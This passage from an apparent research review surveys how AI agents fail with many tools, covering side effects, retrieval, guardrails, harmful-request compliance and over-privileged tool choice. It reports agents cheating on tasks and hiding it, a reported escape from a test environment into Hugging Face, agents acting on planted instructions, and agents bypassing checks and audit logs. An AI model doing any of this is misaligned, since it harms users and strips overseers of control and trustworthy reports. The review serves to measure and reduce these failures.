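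Other results fit either view. The three small models in *HumanMCP* come from three companies and lost almost exactly the same amount. In *ComplexMCP*, the two models that declined with a long list were much weaker on the whole benchmark, with success rates of 15% and 20%, against 42% and 55% for the two that held up. But the weaker two were also older, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of general ability from that of better training on long prompts.

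Someone choosing a small model to save money therefore can't tell from its size or its score on a general benchmark how much extra tools will affect it. They can test this directly by running the same tasks twice, once with only the required tools and once with the whole list. Paturi and colleagues recommend a version of this test, in which every evaluation of a model with tools also includes the same questions without them.

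### Side effects among 300 tools

The studies above measured wrong answers and failed tasks, while *ComplexMCP* also counted side effects. Its 47 hand-written tasks run in seven simulated apps whose contents change as the agent acts. The tasks don't specify which tools to use. Each task starts with different app contents, such as a shopping cart that already holds an item, and some tool calls fail at random, as they might on a poor network.

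After a run, a program compares the apps' data with the correct final state. Let T be the number of entries that the task required the agent to change, M the number of those it changed correctly, and M_b the number of entries that should have stayed the same but did not. Then

**completion rate = M / T**

**side-effect rate = M_b / T**

Li and colleagues call the second figure the misbehaving rate. They count a run as successful only if the agent made every required change and no others, so a successful run cannot have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, by contrast, counted side effects in successful runs.

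In one run, the user asked the agent to sell all shares, open a new position in Apple stock, send a link to a news story and book a flight to Warsaw. Gemini 3 Flash made 69 of the 74 required changes and one unwanted change, a side-effect rate of 1.4%. But it bought the ticket for Carl Lee, the only passenger on file, instead of the user.

The next table gives results for some of the models, all with the full list of tools. The last column is the side-effect rate divided by the success rate. For example, an agent that succeeds 55.3% of the time attempts 1.8 tasks for each one it completes. If each attempt has a side-effect rate of 4.4%, the side effects per completed task add up to 7.9% of the changes a task requires.

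| Agent | Success (%) | Side-effect rate (%) | Side effects per completed task (% of required changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5 | 14.9 | 175 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 | 5.7 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.9 | 8.5 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 2.6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6 | 10.9 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8 | 7.4 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Human volunteers | 93.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

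Llama 3.1 8B had the highest side-effect rate of the 16 models in the study. It was also the most active, with about 19 valid calls per task, plus 6.6 that failed when executed and 6.5 that were malformed. The 405B model made about 6 valid calls and succeeded three times as often. For every task the 8B model completed, it made almost two unwanted changes for each change the task required. An agent like this could leave a user's accounts in a worse state than if it had done nothing.

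However, larger models did not always cause fewer side effects. The 405B model had a higher side-effect rate than the 70B model, and still did slightly worse after adjusting for its higher success rate. The 70B model comes from a later release, so its training may explain the difference. GLM-4.7, one of the more successful models, had the second-highest side-effect rate.

A low rate of side effects can also mean that the agent did very little. GPT-5.1 averaged only 2.6 valid calls per task because it often gave up after an error. In one task it had to "like" a contact's latest post, ran into a network problem and told the user that it couldn't complete the action, even though its list included a tool for that problem. GPT-5.1 caused about as many side effects per completed task as Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded nearly three times as often.

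These figures don't show that the length of the tool list caused the side effects, since every model had all the tools. Li and colleagues trace many of the side effects to agents assuming, without checking, that an app started out empty. In one case, the agent added an item to a cart and paid without looking at what was already there, so the user also bought a banana that had been in the cart. A shorter list would not necessarily prevent this kind of error.

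### What a shorter list removed

Li and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 with shorter tool lists, which they produced by retrieval. A small language model turned the user's request and each tool's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the scaffold gave the agent the 30 or 60 tools whose numbers were closest to the request's. In another version, the agent started with only a search tool and looked for others as it worked.

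| Tools available | Gemini 3 Flash: success (%) | Side-effect rate (%) | Per completed task (%) | Claude Opus 4: success (%) | Side-effect rate (%) | Per completed task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 41.8 | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| Closest 30 | 13.5 | 2.8 | 20.9 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| Closest 60 | 27.7 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 24.8 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Search as needed | 36.9 | 5.9 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 22.0 |

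With 30 tools, Gemini's side-effect rate fell by about a third, but its success rate fell by three quarters, so its side effects per completed task rose from 7.9% to 20.9%. For Claude, this ratio rose only slightly with 30 tools and fell with 60, though the fall could be due to chance, given 47 tasks and three runs.

Whether the shorter list made Gemini safer depends on what happens after a failure. If a person takes over, the relevant measure is side effects per attempt, which fell. Side effects occur only in failed runs, where the average rate was 9.8% with the full list and 3.3% with 30 tools. If the owner sends the agent back until the work is done, the relevant measure is side effects per completed task, which more than doubled. The drop in side effects per attempt seems to have come mostly from the agent doing less. Its completion rate fell from 86% to 22%.

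Retrieval failed because many tools in *ComplexMCP* depend on others that the request does not mention. For example, if the user asks the agent to "like" Jeremy Guzman's latest post, retrieval will probably find the tool that likes a post, because its description is close to the request. But that tool requires Guzman's user ID, which the agent must get from another tool, and if the network fails, the agent needs a third tool to speed up the connection. Similarly, before each share order, the agent must call a tool that waits for the user to enter a password, but a request to sell shares does not mention passwords.

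Agents that could search for tools as they worked did better than those with a fixed list of 30, since an error message could prompt a new search. They still did much worse than agents that saw every tool. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent without the full list may not realize that a useful intermediate tool exists. No fixed list of 30 could have been enough for the hardest tasks, which require more than 30 different tools.

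Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a much larger collection. When agents had to search among 4,450 functions, between 53% and 66% of each model's failures occurred because the right function never appeared in the search results. With a disabled function to work around, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on 489 questions in this setting, about as many as the 510 it failed with 81 functions in the prompt. Search kept the prompt short and gave agents access to far more functions, but errors in finding the right function replaced errors in recognizing it.

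### Shorter lists that helped

Retrieval works better when a request needs only one tool. Laddha and colleagues used three search methods to reduce their 2,000 tools to ten and had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose from those.

| Search method | Correct tool among the ten (%) | Correct tool picked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 2,000 tools) | – | 65 |
| BM25, a standard ranking by shared words | 61.1 | 59 |
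| TF-IDF, a different weighting of shared words | 75.2 | 68 |
| Similarity of meaning | 87.6 | 76 |

The best method raised accuracy by 11 points, while BM25 lowered it by 6. Gemini couldn't pick a tool that the search had missed, so the figures in the last column can't exceed those in the middle column. A short list therefore improves accuracy only if the search finds the right tool more often than the model would pick it from the full list. This is harder with a stronger model, so a search tool that raises a weak model's accuracy could lower a strong one's.

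Anthropic already offers tool search on its Claude platform, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses BM25 to search for tools left out of its initial prompt, according to documentation that Zhang and colleagues cite. BM25's poor result in *HumanMCP* may not carry over to Codex, because *HumanMCP* ran the search only once, on the user's own words, while an agent with a search tool can rephrase its query and try again.

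Zhang and colleagues take a different approach and choose tools by their past usefulness, not their descriptions. Their method, LOTS, starts from a batch of earlier requests of the same kind, which the agent has answered with a larger set of tools. For each request x, it keeps the agent's answer y fixed and removes the output of one tool s from the record. It then measures how much less probable the answer becomes:

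**contribution of s = L(y | full record) − L(y | record without s)**

Here L is the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of the answer. The method averages each tool's contribution over the batch and keeps the highest-scoring tools for future requests of that kind.

In one published example, an agent with 120 tools had to value some goods in another currency and subtract a payment. Removing the output of the document search, the exchange rate tool or the calculator lowered the log-probability of its answer by about 2.5 in each case, while removing the web search output lowered it by only 0.2. After four such requests, the tool-selection method kept only the document search, the exchange rate tool and the calculator. Accuracy on 40 further requests was 67.5% with these three tools and 22.5% with all 120, and the prompt shrank from 1,830 tokens to 143.

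The next table compares ways of cutting a list of 15 tools, for four of the eight models in the study.

| Accuracy (%) | All 15 tools | Closest descriptions | Chosen by the model itself | LOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 20.5 | 31.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.0 | 36.3 | 62.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.7 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 91.4 |

LOTS improved all eight models, with gains of 3.8 to 25 points. Choosing tools by description was far worse than keeping every tool, probably for the same reason as in *ComplexMCP*. A question about a payment in foreign currency doesn't sound like the description of a calculator. The models were also poor at choosing their own tools in advance, and the smallest of the four Qwen and Gemma models shown lost the most by doing so. This is a reason not to rely on a weak model to shorten its own list.

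Cutting the longer lists recovered part of what the models had lost. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8% with 120 tools and 59.8% when LOTS cut the list to 43, which recovered about half of the drop from its score with 15 tools. LOTS made a single list for all ten kinds of request, so each request still came with tools it did not need. Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.5% with all 240 tools and 53.8% with a shortened version of that list.

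LOTS needs a set of similar past requests and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. In these experiments, it also needed some known correct answers to decide how many tools to keep. However, a ranking made with one model can be used for another, and in 18 of 20 such transfers the second model did better than with the full list. LOTS measures which tools a model relied on, which are not always the tools that led it to a correct answer. Its developers ran these tests themselves, mostly on requests that fall into clear, recurring types. An assistant that receives a different request every time would have few similar past requests for the method to use.

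In another test, with longer conversations and more realistic functions, Zhang and colleagues kept every tool available but shortened the descriptions of those that ranked low. The agent could still call these tools because their names and parameters remained. All five models improved. Qwen3-4B rose from 17.7% to 28.1%, and the weakest, Phi-4-mini, from 3.3% to 5.0%. This method avoids the main danger of retrieval, which is losing a necessary tool, but it shortens the prompt less. The published example shrinks from 265 tokens to 202.

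These methods all rank tools by relevance or usefulness, and none accounts for how much damage a tool could do. A request to tidy a mailbox resembles the description of a tool that deletes messages permanently, so retrieval would tend to keep that tool on even a very short list.

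## How do the failures of weaker and stronger models differ?

Weaker models tend to pick the wrong tool and repeat calls that don't help, while stronger models more often fail because they leave out a call they needed. Stronger models also complete more tasks with the same tools. That does not always make them safer, because some harm comes from actions an agent carries out competently.

### Wrong calls and missing calls

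*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of six models by type. Its benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios about email, calendars, customer service, finance, business data and internal company knowledge. Each scenario has a user request, one to seven tools with simulated results, and a reference list of the calls a correct agent would make. In nearly a third of the scenarios, the tools malfunction, for example by returning an error or only part of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the runs and agreed with human judges on 56 of 60 sampled cases.

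The table averages results over three agent frameworks, and the choice of framework made little difference. The last four columns show shares of each model's errors. The few errors not shown were calls made in the wrong order.

| Model | Scenarios correct (%) | Omitted a required call (%) | Chose a wrong tool (%) | Repeated a call (%) | Wrong or missing parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2 | 46.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
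| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 53.2 | 13.0 | 20.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.9 | 57.0 | 13.5 | 21.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.6 | 38.7 | 14.5 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 13.8 | 21.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.6 | 36.8 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 4.6 |

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models call too few tools, while weaker ones choose tools badly or repeat themselves. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this pattern. It has the second-lowest score, but its mix of errors is almost identical to GPT-5.2 Pro's. OpenAI made both models, so the kinds of errors a model makes may depend as much on how its developer trains it as on how capable it is. The weaker models are also weak only by comparison. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters and the other two are larger, so these results may not apply to models as small as those Bellam tested.

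Shares of errors can also mislead, because the weaker models made more errors in total. Multiplying each share by the model's rate of incorrect actions gives a rough count per 100 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 omitted a required call in about 8 scenarios, and the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in about 10. The gap was larger for choosing a wrong tool or repeating a call, which Claude did in about 6 scenarios and DeepSeek in about 15.

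An omitted call can be as serious an error as a wrong one. If an agent forgets to look up an order, the user gets an incomplete answer. But in one of the benchmark's examples, an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, and skipping a similar check before a payment could be expensive. The benchmark records the type of each error but not how much harm it would do, so we can't use it to determine which models made the more harmful ones.

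Scores also fell as the number of tools grew. Claude Opus 4.5, the only model for which Naik and colleagues report this, scored 78.2% in scenarios with one tool and 62.3% in those with seven. However, these were different scenarios, not the same ones with tools added, and a task that comes with seven tools probably requires more calls. Scores fell more as the number of steps grew, from 82.3% for one step to 51.2% for seven. Similarly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, finds that leading models are fairly good at choosing a function for a single request but much worse when they have to keep track of a task over several turns.

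### Checking each call before it runs

Naik and colleagues also built a guardrail, software that inspects each call before the scaffold runs it. The guardrail uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the parameters are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs and whether the call is relevant. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. After two unsuccessful retries, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

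With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrail turned 30 of the 151 failed scenarios (19.9%) into successes and 2 of the 429 successful ones (0.5%) into failures. All six models improved, with gains ranging from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but changed the scores of the three strongest models by less than half a point. For some weaker models, better instructions may therefore be worth trying before a developer pays for a second model to check every call.

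These results may make the guardrail look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped create the scenarios and reference calls, judged the runs and performed the guardrail's checks. Some rescued runs may therefore have succeeded because the guardrail and the judge applied the same standard for correct calls. Seven of the eight researchers also work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform, though they built the guardrail into a different framework, LlamaIndex.

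### Repeating a call that has just failed

Very small models can become more likely to make a call after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan took correct calls and introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. Let π(a | C) be the probability that a model writes the faulty call a after the prompt C, and let C′ be the same prompt followed by the failed call and its error message. Then

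**corrective gain = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C′)**

The gain was negative for all six models, meaning that the record of a failed call made them more likely to repeat it. Among the four possible calls Gumaan compared, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

A higher probability does not always lead the model to repeat the call. When the models wrote the most probable text at each point, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 43% for SmolLM2-135M and 27% for SmolLM2-1.7B, but Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never repeated the call.

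Most of the effect comes from copying. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked, the models still became much more likely to repeat the call. The presence of the call's text in the prompt accounted for 83% of the total effect. In a second test, where the models repaired short programs, the error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but the tendency to copy was far stronger.

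Changing the scaffold can therefore reduce repetition more than changing the error message can. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model then saw the same prompt that had led to the mistake.

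Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect was weaker in larger models. In a line fitted to all six models, the effect reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Repeating an action that has already taken partial effect can do damage, as it did in most of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied, whereas a second failed search only wastes time.

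### Failures without an error message

An error message alerts the agent to a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents notice a fault without one. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and in each faulty run one tool failed once. It timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

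The agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that produced an error message and 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the tool worked properly, so some of the wrong values they seemed to notice may have been false alarms. But a language model judged whether the agents had noticed a fault from what they wrote, so an agent that noticed one and didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

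Kraishan compared models within three pairs, each from the same family, rather than weak models with strong ones. One model in each pair reasoned at length before acting, which often raises scores on difficult tasks. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their partners, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered no more often. Telling models to check every result made no clear difference in the one pair where Kraishan tried it.

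Three or more identical calls in a row occurred in fewer than 2% of the faulty runs, so the repetition that Gumaan found in tiny models may be much rarer in larger ones. Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. But this measure doesn't count the harm when an agent reads a wrong value and passes it on to the user without changing the environment.

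### Do better models err less with the same tools?

Better models seem to make fewer errors overall, and so do less harm with the same tools, but perhaps not fewer errors of every kind. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, even the best model failed in a quarter of scenarios, compared with just over a third for the worst. In *ComplexMCP*, a larger Llama model made unwanted changes more often than a smaller one.

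At least one kind of error can become more common as models grow. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a text to process, for example by translating it or extracting names from it. Each text contained three stray remarks that looked like instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph. To pass, a model had to follow the user's instruction, keep the right format, and treat all three remarks as part of the text without acting on them.

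On this test, called DistractionIF, Qwen3-0.6B passed 66.0% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 37.6%, when neither reasoned before answering. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read too much into the text and treat a leftover note as something the user wants done. They also compared the perplexity of a correct answer with that of an answer to the same question that obeyed the stray remarks. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. For Qwen3-0.6B, the bad answer's perplexity was 2.24 times that of the correct one. For Qwen3-32B it was only 1.30 times as high, so the larger model separated the two less clearly. Part of this narrowing may be because Qwen3-235B wrote the bad answers, and a large model from the same family might find them more probable anyway.

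In *Lost in the Noise*, by contrast, larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy than smaller ones when given distracting text. The results may differ because the distractors in that study were mostly irrelevant or misleading information, while those in this one looked like instructions. Larger models could be better at ignoring useless facts but more inclined to follow useless requests.

The decline is not inevitable. Reasoning before answering helped the larger Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each word, but hurt the ordinary ones with up to 32 billion parameters. Extra training raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 60.0% to 75.5% when the user's instruction was in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. The leading commercial models generally did better than the open ones, but none was fully reliable.

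DistractionIF involves no tool calls, so a model that fails only processes a text badly. But tools that read email or web pages bring the same sort of stray remarks into an agent's prompt, and an agent that can also send or delete things might act on one.

### Capability and disposition

Another view is that greater capability magnifies a model's existing disposition, making a well-behaved model more useful and a badly behaved one more dangerous. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, based on a test of eight models with 53 simulated tools. The agents received 375 harmful requests, some disguised as part of a legitimate project, and 60 harmless ones. The test covers deliberate misuse by users rather than agents' own mistakes, but it shows what agents will do with their tools.

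For each harmful request, Ma and colleagues listed the steps needed to carry it out and marked the harmful ones. Their measure of severity is

**harm progression = harmful steps carried out / harmful steps in the plan**

The third column of figures gives the average of this measure. For the last column, Ma and colleagues told the agent which tool to use at each step.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful steps carried out (%) | Harmful requests refused when told the tools (%) |
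|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76.0 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 15.0 | 34.1 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 1.7 | 55.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2 | 1.7 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0 | 19.0 | 78.9 | 40.0 |

Capability had no consistent effect on how the models handled harmful requests. Ma and colleagues rate the two Qwen3-235B models, which are the same size, as the most capable of the eight. The Instruct version refused about three quarters of the harmful requests. The Thinking version, which reasons before it acts, refused about a quarter and carried out nearly three times as large a share of the harmful steps. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning weakened the Thinking version's safety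 training. In the other families, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini behaved almost identically, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer harmful requests than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures are good evidence that capability does not determine what a model will attempt. They are weaker evidence that capability increases harm, since Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models, carried out the largest share of harmful steps. However, the measure counts only steps, and a more capable agent might do more damage in the same number of steps by choosing better targets or hiding its work.

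All eight models refused more often when they were told which tools to use. Ma and colleagues conclude that the work of planning and choosing tools competes with a model's safety training. If so, a large tool set could make an agent less likely to refuse a harmful request. But being told the right tools may also have made the purpose of a disguised request more obvious, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

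The GPT-5 models also refused partway through tasks more often than the others did. GPT-5 made about three quarters of its refusals after it had started work, and GPT-5 Mini made about half. The other models nearly always refused at the beginning or not at all. Stopping partway limits the harm from a bad decision if the agent has not already done something irreversible.

Cheating is another sign of a model's disposition. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating means either fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted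 a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists other results from the same test, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

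The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Greater capability may explain part of their lead, but the wide gaps between developers suggest that training also matters. A model with a low rate on one test may still behave badly on another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), and most did not admit it when asked.

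### When incompetence limits the harm

A weak agent may start a harmful action but be unable to finish it. The 2025 WASP paper, which tested web agents against planted instructions, called this "security by incompetence". On this view, a stronger model with the same tools could be more dangerous, even if it were no more inclined to cause harm.

Ma and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call the "Complexity Paradox": several of their agents refused more often on tasks that needed a longer series of tool calls. They attribute this to planning failures that looked like refusals, not to better judgement. The results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation, because the model refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. But telling the agents which tools to use made every model refuse more often, and it should have made refusals rarer if poor planning caused most of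 them.

Lack of skill also did little to limit the harm once an agent had agreed to a request. Based on the published figures, Qwen3-32B carried out about 94% of the harmful steps in requests it did not refuse, and the far larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking carried out about 95%. The simulated tools returned results prepared in advance, which probably made the tasks easier to complete than they would be on real systems.

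This protection is no longer reliable for the strongest models. InternetUA reported that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Weaker models are less likely than stronger ones to complete a harmful action, especially one with many steps. Suppose the action takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The agent then completes the action with probability qⁿ. For a ten-step action, that is 35% if q is 0.9 and 90% if q is 0.99. For a one-step action, the figures are 90% and 99%, so the weaker agent is almost as likely to cause the harm.

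Many accidents with tools take only one step, such as deleting the wrong folder, so an agent can cause them without planning well. In *ComplexMCP*, the weakest Llama model had the highest side-effect rate of any model tested. A more powerful tool can also let an agent do in one call what used to take ten, in which case poor planning does little to prevent a weak agent from causing harm.

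## Do more powerful tools make failures more damaging?

More powerful tools make failures more damaging, and agents tend to use them even when they don't need to, especially after a less powerful tool has failed. Small models do this often, but so do some very large ones.

### One change, six tools

ToolPrivBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, gives agents several tools that can all do the same job. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to change an employee's manager. Three of the agent's tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks, notifications and audit log. The other three have far more privilege. One writes directly to the employee database, one forces the change through the IT department's console, and one uses master credentials to change every company directory at once.

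The choice of tool matters mostly when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent swaps the two employee numbers and makes Jenkins the manager of Thorne. The personnel system might reject the change. If it didn't, someone would probably receive a notification, and the log would show what to reverse. The database tool skips the checks and notifications, so the error could go unnoticed for weeks. The directory tool would copy the error into every system that relies on those directories.

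Yang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of excess privilege. A tool may use an administrator's authority, affect more people or systems than necessary, make a permanent change where a temporary one would do, skip a safety check, or reveal more data than the task requires. Wider reach increases the damage, while permanent changes and skipped checks make it harder to undo or catch. Extra data is a risk even when the agent uses the tool correctly, because the data stays in the agent's prompt and the agent may later pass it on.

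The effect on expected harm is easy to calculate. Let e be the probability that the agent gets the change wrong, and h the share of runs in which it uses a high-privilege tool. Let s₁ be the severity of an error made with an ordinary tool and s₂ the severity of the same error made with a high-privilege one. If e is the same for both kinds of tool, then

**expected harm = e × [(1 − h)s₁ + hs₂]**

As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an error in each run, e, is 5%, and that an error takes 10 minutes to fix with an ordinary tool and 300 with a high-privilege one. If the agent uses high-privilege tools in 10% of runs, the expected harm is about 2 minutes per run. At 65%, it is about 10 minutes. If the owner removes those tools, it falls to half a minute, and the agent can still do the task. If a weaker model makes more errors and also uses powerful tools more often, the two effects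 multiply.

### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

ToolPrivBench has 544 scenarios from eight fields, including health care, databases and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario includes three ordinary and three high-privilege tools. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone.

The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool worked. The high-privilege tools always worked. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried every ordinary tool.

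The table shows the results for all eleven models, with separate figures for three of the five kinds of excess privilege. Some of the overall rates are calculated from the published breakdown.

| Model | All scenarios (%) | Administrator's authority (%) | Skipped checks (%) | Wider reach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 83.5 | 87.1 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
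| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The two smallest models used unnecessarily powerful tools most often. But Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, still did so in a third of scenarios, so using a larger model isn't enough to prevent this. Among the unnecessarily powerful tools, most models chose those that affect more people least often. Yang and colleagues suggest that models prefer tools that remove an obstacle, such as a permission requirement or an approval step, to tools with this wider reach.

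At least in GPT-5.2, errors led to most of the choices to use a high-privilege tool. The model chose one first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

Switching tools during an outage is sometimes reasonable, and the agent had permission to use all six tools in these scenarios. But in every case counted here, it still had an ordinary tool it hadn't tried. The benchmark also doesn't measure damage, because its tools are simulated and the high-privilege ones always did exactly what the agent asked. The rates therefore show how often an agent exposes its user to a more severe failure, not how often such a failure happens.

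### What the published rates leave out

A follow-up study shows how much these rates depend on the test's design. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. When no tool failed, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%. When the ordinary tools failed on the first call, the rates were 56.6% and 63.4%. A small agent may therefore look safe in a demonstration but use high-privilege tools far more often when a service goes down. Parkinson and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the larger models.

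The original measure also leaves out many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. It does not count a high-privilege call if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. Kimi K2.5 had an over-privileged rate of 18.0% in the follow-up, but it used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 18.6% and 62.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained low on the broader measure, at 16.0% and 7.9%.

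Llama 3.1 8B's result changed most between the studies, from 55.9% to 12.9%. After its first error, Llama often called a tool that did not exist, which ended the run before it could choose a powerful one. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies differed in tool order and in how they ran the models. One published rate for a small model is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another scaffold.

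### Labelling tools by privilege

Parkinson and colleagues ran the follow-up mainly to find out whether agents choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. They added a label to each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In the Jenkins scenario, the ordinary tools were rated 3 or 4 and the others 8 or 9. In other conditions, they instructed the models to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure, either with or without the labels. The study consisted of 27,456 runs.

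In the table, "early use" is the original measure and means using a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. "Any use" also includes later calls. The first three models are small enough to run on a laptop, and the other five ran on hosted services.

| Model | Early use: no labels (%) | Labels (%) | Labels and instruction (%) | Any use: no labels (%) | Labels (%) | Labels and instruction (%) |
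|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
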